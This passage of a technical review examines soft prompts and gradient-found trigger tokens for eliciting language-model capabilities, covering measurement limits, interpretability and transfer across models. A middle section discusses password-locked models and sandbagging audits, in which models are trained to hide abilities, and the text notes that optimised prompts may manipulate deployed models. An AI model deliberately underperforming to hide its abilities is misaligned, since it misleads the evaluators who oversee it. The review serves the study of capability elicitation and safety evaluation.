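A more serious problem is that the definition refers to the best possible prompt of each length, while the experiments measure the best one that training found. No training run covered its full dataset even once, and for most of the larger models, the loss on the pathfinding task was still falling when training stopped. Incomplete training probably explains why 64 vectors did worse than 16 on that task. Nordby also used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout, a three-hundredth of Lester and colleagues' rate, and says that the settings were not ideal for every task.

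The repetition results show how misleading this can be. With 64 vectors, the smallest model had a loss of 0.005 on a nine-token string but 0.32 on a five-token string. At a loss threshold of 0.01, the shorter string would count as less accessible. Nordby attributes the discrepancy to unstable training.

Kuratov and colleagues trained one vector to make the 160-million-parameter Pythia reproduce up to 80 tokens of text almost perfectly. Nordby's single vector couldn't make the same model repeat nine tokens, with a remaining loss of 4.04. Nordby's task was harder in one respect, because the vector had to work after many different passages of text. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that better training would have shortened some of the measured distances.

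Another weakness of saturation is that it shows where the gains stop but not whether the model can do the task. In the skipping task, the model has to predict a token further ahead instead of the next one. The first vector brought most of the improvement in the 410-million-parameter model, which makes the behaviour look easily accessible. But a loss of 7.10 corresponds to a probability below 0.1% for the correct token, and Nordby suspects the prompt may just have made common tokens more likely.

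The saturation point also depends on the choice of ε. Between 64 and 256 vectors, each extra vector lowered the 160-million-parameter model's chess loss by 0.0003 on average. With ε = 0.001, saturation would come before 256 vectors, although the loss was still falling at 1,024.

### Vectors are not a standard unit

A vector can carry far more information in some models than in others. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much a single vector added when a model reproduced passages from old books.

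| Model | Longest text from one vector | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 80 tokens | 396 bits |
| Pythia, 410 million | 96 tokens | 431 bits |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 160 tokens | 793 bits |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 512 tokens | 2,120 bits |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |

Ten vectors for the smallest model here have less total capacity than one vector for the largest. If a task takes ten vectors in the smallest model and one in the largest, the capability isn't necessarily more accessible in the largest, because its one vector may contain just as much instruction. Multiplying the number of vectors by the capacity of each would make comparisons between models fairer, although a prompt may not use its full capacity.

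Long soft prompts can also give a model new information. Kuratov and colleagues found that a prompt's capacity grows almost in proportion to its number of vectors. If this holds for longer prompts, 64 vectors could supply the 160-million-parameter Pythia with about 25,000 bits. A chess move in Nordby's notation takes about 12 bits, six for the starting square and six for the destination, so 25,000 bits could store about 2,100 moves. The chess prompts were also conditional soft prompts, which are produced by small trained networks. With 1,024 vectors, these networks have about 102 million trained parameters, nearly two-thirds as many as the model itself.

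A large conditional distance can therefore mean that the model has an ability that is hard to reach, or that the model lacked the ability and training the prompt added part of it. A random-weight control would help distinguish the two.

A related method for fine-tuning has controls built in. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, vary the share of parameters that training can change. They test whether a model picks up a suspected behaviour with fewer trainable parameters than it needs for control behaviours, or than other models need for the same behaviour. Their measure is

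R = score after training a share p of the parameters ÷ score after training all of them.

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of a LoRA adapter's parameters on examples of each behaviour, R was 0.64 for the fake code runs and 0 for the other two. The difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters for the model to learn anything, or enough for it to learn all three.

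This suggests using Nordby's measure to compare a suspected ability with a similar one that the model is known to lack. The difference in the number of vectors needed would be more informative than either number alone.

### Does a failed search show that an ability is missing?

Evaluators would especially like to use soft prompts to rule out dangerous abilities. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its workings from a soft prompt, because the optimiser that trained it necessarily had access to them. But pretraining changed the weights, and its success doesn't guarantee that gradients can find an input that brings out a given ability. Some of Lester and colleagues' T5 models scored 0% with trained prompts because of a quirk in their output. Theoretical work on prefixes also allows that there may be skills that only changing the weights can bring out.

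To find out how often a method misses an ability, researchers need models with abilities that are hidden but known to exist. Roger (2023), in *Password-locked models*, proposed making such models, and Greenblatt and colleagues developed the idea. They trained a strong model to answer as well as it could when a question included a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Performance with the password shows what the model can do, and an elicitation method has to recover that performance without the password.

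Fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

But the method needed good examples. Training on a weaker model's solutions, no matter how many, left performance well below the level reached with the password. Reinforcement learning, which used no examples and instead rewarded correct answers, recovered most of the programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to learn from.

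Later results are mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic hid abilities in models with 70 billion parameters. Prompting didn't reliably recover these abilities, but training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model. This training sometimes improved models that hadn't been locked too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been locked. A team asked to identify the locked models got only two out of five right, even though it was allowed to train them.

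In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a password-locked Mistral model recovered less of its ability than putting five solved examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 28.2% and LoRA 39.2%, while the examples gave 57.8%. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning alone would have badly underestimated the model. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% of the lost performance on what appears to be the same model by editing its internal state.

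### The missing test of soft prompts

Nobody appears to have published a test of soft prompts on password-locked models. Greenblatt et al. studied methods that change the weights, and considered their models poorly suited to testing prompts because they hadn't made the models resistant to clever wording. Taylor et al. and Niyigaba et al. each compared many other techniques but did not include soft prompts. The closest test using trigger tokens is in *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), where gradient search often stopped password-locked models from refusing. However, the researchers counted how often the models answered without refusing, not how often the answers were correct.

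The omission is surprising because Roger had suggested prompt tuning for this purpose. Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, so it may overstate what the model could already do. Roger thought a more restricted method, such as prompt tuning, might give a tighter estimate, but wanted proof that it could unlock password-locked models before anyone trusted it on deceptive models.

The result of such a test would be unusually easy to interpret, because a soft prompt that works is certain to exist. Greenblatt and colleagues' default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. The embeddings of those words, in the same two places, are a soft prompt of roughly 20 vectors that unlocks the model. If training with that many vectors failed, the cause would be the search rather than the limits of prompting.

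Le and colleagues' results suggest that the search might get stuck early. They compared the model's internal state with and without the password and found a direction that separated the two. As they moved the state along this direction, accuracy stayed at the locked level for about half the distance and then rose steeply. If the loss is just as flat at first, gradients will do little there to guide the training of a soft prompt. But the same shift worked for every question, so a soft prompt, which is also the same for every question, might be able to produce something similar.

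The closest experiment with soft prompts is Nordby's attempt to undo chat training in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The chat version predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the base version, with a loss of 2.334 compared with 2.310. Giving each version its own 64-vector prompt lowered the losses to 2.294 for the chat version and 2.285 for the base version, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. The chat version still tended to slip into dialogue. This shows that a soft prompt can partly reverse the effects of fine-tuning, but chat training wasn't meant to hide an ability, and the original gap was small.

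Nordby has also suggested a more general contest between fine-tuning and soft prompts. One side fine-tunes a model to show some behaviour only for certain inputs, and the other tries to elicit that behaviour with soft prompts. If fine-tuning can create behaviours of this kind that no soft prompt can elicit, soft prompts are a poor way to rule out dangerous abilities. If large soft prompts succeed every time, after several runs with different settings, then failing to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

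The contest could start with password-locked models. Control models that never had the ability would show how much the prompts teach. Many rounds would be needed, because even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Using password-locked models might also make soft prompts look better than they are. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden by fine-tuning may be easier to recover than those hidden for other reasons, since the locked model was trained to do the task when given the password.

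## What the learned prompts mean

A prompt search can raise a model's score without revealing how the prompt works. If researchers could interpret the prompt, they could check whether it explains the task, hints at the answers or does something else. Interpreting a soft prompt means turning its vectors back into words. Trigger tokens are already words, but researchers still have to work out why "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" helps a model classify film reviews.

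### Reading each vector as its nearest token

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the closest token in the vocabulary. If e(w) is the embedding of token w, the reading of a vector s is

token(s) = argmax over w of s · e(w).

Some researchers use distance, or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, instead of the dot product.

The tokens nearest to a learned prompt's vectors are usually nonsense. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a prompt of four vectors that makes a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model answer concisely. The nearest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". None of them was close to its vector, with cosines around 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

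The token nearest to a trained prompt vector often shows only where the search began. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* examined six models and found that 84 to 100% of the trained vectors were still closest to their starting token. In five of these models, the vectors had nevertheless moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34. This can happen because a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most tokens. Even a weak similarity to the starting token is then greater than the similarity to any other.

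### Prompts that read as an unrelated text

A reading can also be fluent and completely wrong. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to do one task while reading as a text about something else. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

Loss(S) + γ · (1/n) Σ ‖s_i − e(t_i)‖².

Here t_1 to t_n are the tokens of the chosen text, s_i is the soft-prompt vector at position i, and γ sets how strongly the penalty pulls each vector towards its token. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.01 and started each search from the embeddings of the chosen text.

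They chose 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large pretraining collection. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length from the same starting points without the penalty. The table shows average accuracy for GPT-2 Large and how well the words of the reading matched the chosen text.

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty | Match with the chosen text |
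|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Making a prompt read as something irrelevant lowered accuracy by at most two points. One prompt read as a line of code that keeps a number within a range, and it still sorted film reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy. Prompts that read as a correct description of their task did no better, with an average relative loss in accuracy of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

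Khashabi and colleagues explain this with geometry. Each token is the nearest one to a region of infinitely many vectors. The prompt enters the network before its first layer, so the later layers can turn small differences within a region into large differences in behaviour. Very short prompts allow less of this variation, and with four tokens the match with the chosen text fell below 60%.

The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist and are easy to find, but not that an ordinary search produces them. The readings also sometimes contained information about the task. In one example, the chosen sentence ended with "passive sheep", and a prompt that read "terrible sheep" scored 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for one that matched the sentence exactly. "Terrible" is one of the five labels in that task. But an auditor couldn't rely on such hints, because a developer could train a prompt that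 ranks job applicants unfairly while its nearest tokens describe a fair procedure.

### The same effect in image models

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in models that combine text and images. They used one model that generates images, one that finds objects in them and one that classifies them. For each, they trained the embedding of a new word to stand for a visual concept, such as a sombrero. They started from the embedding of an existing word and limited how far the search could move from it.

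Researchers trained 4,800 embeddings, one for each combination of 40 concepts, ten starting words, three models and four distance limits. Performance stopped improving once the search could move half the distance from the starting word to its nearest neighbour. Within that limit, the learned embedding is always still closer to the starting word than to any other word. Whether the starting word was related to the concept made no noticeable difference.

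Trabucco and colleagues traced one trained embedding through the network that processes text for the image generator. The embedding stood for a sombrero but lay close to "strawberry". The generator drew strawberries when they cut the network off after its early layers, and a sombrero when they kept all the layers. The researchers compare the trained embeddings to adversarial attacks, because a small change to an unrelated word controls the output in the last layers.

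### What readable trigger tokens have in common

Trigger tokens don't have this translation problem, but gibberish is still hard to study. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, made it easier by adding a readability pressure to the search. Their method, FluentPrompt, minimises

−(1 − λ) log p(correct label) − λ log p(prompt),

where p(prompt) is the probability that the model itself gives to the prompt as text. After each gradient step, the method adds some random noise and replaces each vector with its nearest token. The noise helps it find many different prompts, and shrinks as the search goes on.

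Shi and colleagues generated 40 ten-token prompts per task for GPT-2 Large, and another 40 by running the same search without the noise or the readability term.

| Task | Empty prompt | Plain search, average | FluentPrompt, average | Plain search, best | FluentPrompt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 75.8% | 83.4% | 85.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
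| News topics | 49.7% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 80.5% | 79.5% |

Prompts therefore don't need to be gibberish to score well, at least on these tasks. The higher averages may come from the noise rather than the readability, because the plain search had neither. The FluentPrompt prompts are also only relatively readable. Those for film reviews had an average perplexity of roughly 10,000, compared with about a million for the plain search, while the more natural examples in the paper have perplexities below 20.

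The five-token prompt `Kubrick, "The Shining` raised accuracy on film reviews to 87.5%, about the same as a gibberish prompt containing "disgusting" and "Rated". For Amazon reviews, "scathing." followed by line breaks and a quotation mark reached 83.1%. None of the prompts contained instructions. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-2 Large was not trained to follow them.

They identified two properties that effective prompts share. One is that they correct the model's preference for certain labels. To measure this, Shi and colleagues gave the model a neutral sentence such as "This is a movie review" and computed the entropy of its label probabilities,

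H = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

For two labels, H is 0.69 if the model considers them equally likely and 0.33 if it gives one of them 90%. Prompts with higher entropy tended to be more accurate on all three tasks. The paper gives two slightly different sets of correlations, all between 0.4 and 0.8. The link between entropy and accuracy would explain why negative words such as "disappointing" help if the model is otherwise too inclined to answer "positive".

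The other property is topic. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the ten best prompts for film reviews and counted an average of 23.4 words such as "movie" and "director", compared with 1.3 for random sentences. However, they didn't compare good prompts with bad ones from the same search, so this alone doesn't show that the topic makes a prompt effective.

They then searched for prompts with these two properties without using labels. The resulting prompts scored 88.2% on film reviews, 85.3% on Amazon reviews and 68.0% on news. On the two review tasks, they were nearly as good as or better than the average FluentPrompt. An existing label-free method, which adjusts for how probable each label word is regardless of the input, scored 85.6%, 76.2% and 64.1%. This is some of the clearest evidence that a learned prompt can elicit an ability, because the search used no labels that could have leaked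 into the prompt. The search did assume that the labels are about equally common, which was true of the film reviews and the news articles.

### Which trigger tokens carry the effect

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied unreadable prompts that GCG had produced to mimic readable ones. They used 17 open models with up to about 3 billion parameters, and also trained a small model on children's stories. Its vocabulary consists of whole words, which makes gibberish prompts for it easier to read.

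They removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two prompts make every continuation equally likely and grows as the probabilities diverge:

KL(p, p′) ≈ average over continuations d of [log P(d | p) − log P(d | p′)].

The continuations are texts that the model wrote in response to p.

A few tokens accounted for most of a learned prompt's effect, and many of the others had little effect. For the story model, one learned copy of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ended "glanced dancers." Removing the final full stop changed the behaviour by 16.2, while removing any other token changed it by at most 2.8. Across the models, the most influential token was more often punctuation than any other type, though nouns were the most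 common type of token.

The readable prompts also depended heavily on punctuation and nouns, so this pattern isn't specific to gibberish. The final full stop matters so much partly because a left-to-right model predicts the next word from the last position. Some copies also contained recognisable keywords. The copy of a request to construct a web address for a book website included "books" and "URL", and "URL" was its second most influential token.

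The copies also used tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in ordinary text, and the model may have learned these tokens less well. Simple classifiers could distinguish the copies from the originals with high accuracy using a few numbers from the model's internal state. Yet setting these numbers to zero usually disrupted the copies no more than the originals.

Melamed and colleagues also compared a model's predictions for a prompt and its copy at each layer, treating that layer as the last. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. The model therefore reaches nearly the same output through different intermediate steps.

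### Letting the model describe a soft prompt

Reading vectors one by one assumes that each has a meaning of its own. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, instead let the model process the whole soft prompt before describing it. Their method, InSPEcT, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the internal vectors at the prompt's positions in one layer.
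2. Give the same model a list of task descriptions, such as one for sorting user feedback into bug reports, feature requests and compliments. End the list with a row of placeholder letters.
3. Replace the internal vectors of the placeholders, at a chosen layer, with the saved ones, and let the model continue the text.

Llama 2 described a soft prompt for film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". One description of a news prompt was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" The best descriptions named every class and shared 80 to 90% of their words with a description written for the task. More accurate soft prompts had better descriptions on average, but some descriptions were uninformative, especially early in training.

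Naming the classes is weak evidence that the method has recovered the prompt's meaning. Training makes the label words more probable, so they may appear in whatever the model writes with that prompt. Ramati and colleagues also ran a more demanding test with SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. SNLI has known shortcuts, such as the association between the word "outside" and entailment.

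Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and asked the model to describe the features it used for each class. As training went on, shortcut words became more common in the descriptions, while other frequent words became rarer. When a description contained a shortcut word, the model also tended to choose the associated class too often, but there was no such bias on average when the word was absent. The descriptions therefore helped to predict the model's mistakes, which a merely plausible summary of the task couldn't do. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation and that the descriptions don't work as replacements for the soft prompts.

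Sometimes the behaviour a soft prompt produces interferes with the model's description of the prompt. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports that when a soft prompt made Gemma respond in Spanish, the model also described the prompt in Spanish. Its descriptions of the prompt that produces concise answers included "Rewrite." and a garbled sentence about summarising the instruction.

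The remedy was to train the vectors to fill the gap in phrases such as "Be …", "Act …" and "You should …", instead of placing them alone before the user's message. The descriptions then included "Be concise." and "Please respond in Spanish." The researcher could check these easily because the training target was the model's own responses to known written instructions. "Be concise." matched the original instruction exactly, so that text version kept the full effect.

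A harder target had no written prompt behind it. The learned prompt had to imitate a version of the model whose internal state had been shifted so that it wrote like a literary narrator. The prompt closed 66% of the KL divergence from the target when its vectors were placed in a sentence, and 76% when they weren't. The descriptions ranged from "Emulate J.G. Ballard." to the voice of Iaeb Jagthos, who doesn't exist. A related write-up, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, states that no single description captures the whole behaviour. This is early evidence, from only three targets and one model. The method also can't explain an existing soft prompt, because it changes how the prompt is trained.

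### Translating soft prompts into text

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn soft prompts into descriptions of their tasks. They had first trained the soft prompts, of 20 vectors each, on the same model for thousands of tasks. One translator learned from invented classification tasks with five labels each, and another from a more varied set of 539 language tasks.

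The first translator found 80% of the labels in new tasks. Given a soft prompt for sorting sentences about musical instruments, it listed all five correct instruments but added a harp, a cello and a banjo. InSPEcT found none of the labels in this collection. It needs a suitable pair of layers, and a model with 32 layers has 1,024 pairs, most of which produce nonsense. Kongsomjit and colleagues picked the pair whose output best matched known descriptions, but someone auditing an unknown prompt wouldn't have a true description to compare with the output.

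Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were more than plausible guesses by using them as prompts. They generated ten descriptions per task, chose the one that worked best on training examples, and tested it on new examples. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

| Text from | Share of the soft prompt's score | At least as good as a generic prompt |
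|---|---|---|
| Translator | 32% | 84% of tasks |
| InSPEcT | 13% | 47% of tasks |

The generic prompt contained no information about the task. The original task descriptions, written by people, scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, while the soft prompts scored about 0.7. Even a perfect translation of a soft prompt into a task description would therefore have fallen far short of it, so the translator's score of 0.22 is weak evidence that the translation lost most of what mattered. Much of the difference between the soft prompts and the descriptions may come from format, because ROUGE-L penalises a correct answer in a long sentence. Some may also come from information in the 450 examples used to train each soft prompt.

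The translator's training limits what it can reveal, because the target was always a description of the task, regardless of how the soft prompt achieved its score. If a prompt had made the model answer "bishop" to every question about a person's position, as AutoPrompt's did with BERT, the training target would still have been something like "name the position this person held". Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task, but not how the prompt solves it. It can also get the task badly wrong, as when it described a prompt for rating film reviews as one for identifying invitations and calls to retweet.

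### Compressed instructions or exploits?

Translating a soft prompt into text makes sense if the prompt is a compressed instruction that a good enough reader could recover. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) question this assumption in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*. They found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them with text may be misleading. On their view, the search exploits the model's internal workings rather than finding an instruction, and they argue that unreadable prompts could become a way to manipulate deployed models.

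The prompts that read as unrelated texts, the results from image models and the internal state of the Gemma model all support this view. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text reconstructed the state produced by the ordinary "concise" prompt with an error about 50 times as large as for random tokens.

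However, several methods recovered accurate descriptions from soft prompts, and the descriptions from SNLI predicted the model's biases. FluentPrompt's search also found readable text that worked about as well as gibberish.

The "concise" prompt suggests that a soft prompt can put a model into a very unusual internal state and still produce a behaviour that plain words would have produced. The two-word written instruction activated 532 features in a middle layer, and the ordinary soft prompt activated only 5 of them. Yet the soft prompt closed 97% of the KL divergence between the model's behaviour with and without the instruction. An unusual internal state is therefore no evidence that a prompt taught the model something new.

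A soft prompt for mathematics is harder to explain as a compressed instruction. On 100 new questions, the 256-vector prompt in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* removed 86.8% of the KL divergence between the model and the version trained further by reinforcement learning. With the prompt, the model questioned its intermediate results more often, becoming more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". But written instructions to check its work removed at most 2.1% of the divergence, and a higher reasoning-effort setting removed none.

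The prompt seems to work mostly while the model is writing its answer. When only the answer's tokens could attend to the prompt, 80% of the improvement remained, compared with 33% when only the input's tokens could. The prompt therefore seems more like a constant influence on the model's writing than a message read once at the start. The comparison with written instructions is less conclusive than it looks, because an instruction could improve the model's accuracy without making it choose the same words as the other version. Text found by gradient search might also have done better than the handwritten instructions.

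Nordby replies to Bailey and colleagues that exploiting the model is the aim when evaluators use soft prompts. This is a good answer for an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, but not for one estimating what ordinary users could achieve.

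## Whether learned prompts survive a change of model, data or wording

Gradient search fits a prompt to one model and one set of examples. If the prompt stops working when either changes, its score is weak evidence about anything beyond that combination. This matters most to evaluators of closed models, because they can't use the model's own gradients to find prompts.

### Why text moves between models more easily than vectors

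Anyone can paste trigger tokens into any model that accepts text, but a model with a different vocabulary may split the string into different tokens. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as "slalomgraphers", which AutoPrompt assembled from word pieces in BERT's vocabulary.

A soft prompt may not even fit another model, since vectors of 4,096 numbers can't be used in a model whose embeddings have 2,560. Even when the lengths match, the numbers mean different things in different models. If someone swaps the first two coordinates of every embedding in a model and adjusts the weights to match, the model responds to any text exactly as before, but a soft prompt trained on the original now has two coordinates in the wrong places. Separately trained models differ by far more than two swapped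 coordinates.

Rakotonirina and colleagues moved OptiPrompt's soft prompts for factual questions between seven BERT-era models without changing them. All seven models had embeddings of 768 numbers. The prompts scored 40 to 48% on the models they were trained on and less than 5% on every unrelated model. Between a model and its compressed version, they scored 12 to 41%, probably because the compressed version was initialized with the larger model's embeddings.

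### Unreadable copies of ordinary prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues also tried their gibberish copies of readable prompts on other models. The search looks for a copy under which the model's responses to the original prompt are as probable as possible, which also lowers the KL divergence between the two prompts. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", it found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. With natural logarithms, a typical response to the original is about 40 times less probable under the copy. GPT-4's fluent guess at the original prompt, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4. The gibberish may be closer partly because it keeps the request for two ways ("két" is Hungarian for "two").

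Melamed and colleagues gave 100 such copies, all found with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, to 13 other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt on a scale from 1 to 3. Vicuna got the top rating on 71 of the copies, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest, on 36.

The copies therefore worked about as well on some other models as on their own. But each search had started from GPT-4's readable guess, and many copies still contain its keywords. A capable model may infer the request from words like "aerate soil" and "ways", as a person could. The experiment had no control prompt with only the keywords in random order, which would have helped test this. The ratings also measure whether a response is on topic, so they don't show that a prompt that raises accuracy on one model would do so on another.

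It is also unclear which model to search on. Within the Pythia family, copies worked well when moved from large models to small ones, but less well in the other direction. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests with factual questions, however, prompts found on larger models tended to lose more accuracy when moved to other models.

### Factual prompts moved between older models

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on 15 models and tested each model's trigger tokens on all the others. The table shows accuracy on LAMA facts whose answers are in every model's vocabulary.

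| Model tested | Hand-written prompts | Trigger tokens from BERT-base | Its own trigger tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.8% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.4% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| T5-large | 28.2% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| Average of all 14 other models | 21.1% | 25.2% | 31.6% |

On average, BERT's trigger tokens kept about two-fifths of the advantage that a model's own trigger tokens had over hand-written prompts. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 26.9%, so even the advantage that carried over may not reflect knowledge. Success on a second model doesn't rule out leaked answers, because a token that hints at the answer can work on both models. "Consecrated", for example, suggests a bishop to any model that has learned English.

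Rakotonirina and colleagues also split the search between two models, using one model's gradients to select candidate tokens and the other model to evaluate them. With BERT-base for selection and T5-large for evaluation, average accuracy across the 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%, although accuracy on BERT-base itself fell from 50.1% to 41.1%. Other pairs did worse. With T5-large for selection and GPT-2 Medium for evaluation, the average was 16.0%, lower than with prompts from either model alone.

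These models date from 2018 to 2020, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Current models follow instructions far better, which could make them either better at interpreting trigger tokens found for another model or less affected by them.

### Carrying a soft prompt to another model

One way to move a soft prompt to another model is to train a translation between the two models' embedding spaces. *PromptEmbedder* (2026), which uses soft prompts to represent texts as vectors, multiplies each prompt vector by a trained matrix that converts it to the length and coordinates of the new model's embeddings. Each new model stays frozen but needs its own matrix.

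Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, use a small model as an intermediary. Their method, POST, is for users who want a soft prompt for a company's model but don't want to show the company their data. It has three steps:

1. The company trains a small model to imitate its large one. Wang and colleagues reduced Llama 2 from 32 layers to 2.
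2. The user trains a soft prompt on the small model with private data and sends only the prompt to the company.
3. The company trains a new prompt for the large model on public texts. The loss rewards the new prompt for matching the small model's predictions, and for changing the large model's predictions in the same way as the original prompt changed the small model's.

The table shows accuracy on four classification tasks.

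| Task | Llama 2 without a learned prompt | Small model with its prompt | Same prompt moved directly | After POST | Prompt trained on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78.7% | 78.8% | 55.3% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| Tweets | 44.5% | 54.1% | 41.7% | 61.2% | 72.0% |
| News | 76.6% | 77.9% | 54.2% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | 53.1% | 83.8% | 33.0% | 87.4% | 92.4% |

Llama 2 performed worse with the prompt moved over directly than with no learned prompt. With the better of two public datasets, POST recovered between 60 and 87% of the possible gain. With the other, accuracy on opinions was 76.2%, below that of the small model. When Wang and colleagues used a small model of the same design that hadn't learned to imitate Llama 2, accuracy on tweets after the transfer fell from 61.2% to 45.7%.

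A second version clipped the gradients and added noise to them, which limits how much any one private example can affect the prompt. Accuracy after the transfer was still 89.9% on film reviews and 82.6% on news. The limit was loose, but the result suggests that most of the gain didn't come from memorising particular examples. The gain could still have come from general patterns in the training data, such as which answers are common.

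Direct transfer did less badly in a recent test than in the one with BERT-era models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* loaded prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Average precision in finding objects rose from 9.9 to 10.7, compared with 14.7 for the same prompts on their original model. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and fell by an average of 3.1 on the other 7. If the prompts had no real effect, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least 13 of the 20 datasets improving. A comparison with random vectors would help, because Janusko and colleagues found that these sometimes raise scores too.

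The researchers also turned each prompt into a written description and gave the newer model that instead of the vectors. The vectors did better on 18 of the 20 datasets, so text isn't always the better way to transfer a soft prompt to another model.

### Testing a model without its gradients

An evaluator outside the company that owns a closed model can't use POST on it, because the last step trains a prompt with the large model's gradients. The evaluator could instead try trigger tokens from an open model, but a low score would be hard to interpret, because the closed model may lack the ability or the prompt may just not have transferred to it.

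Splitting the search between two models is more promising, because only the model that proposes candidate tokens has to supply gradients. The model that tests them only has to return the probability of the correct answer. In two of the three pairs that Rakotonirina and colleagues tried in 2023, the testing model did better with tokens from the split search than with tokens found using its own gradients. T5-large scored 44.5% with tokens that BERT-base had proposed and 42.0% with tokens from its own search. Nothing comparable has been shown for a current closed model, but the method would suit one whose interface returns probabilities.

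Other searches need only the model's answers. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B write instructions about tone, ritual or persona that were unrelated to the task. A filter rejected task-related words, such as "calculate" for mathematics. The search tested 24 instructions, kept the best five, and had the model write variations on them for three rounds.

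On Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, which searches for task-related instructions, and 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompts. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did about as well as the best alternative, or slightly worse.

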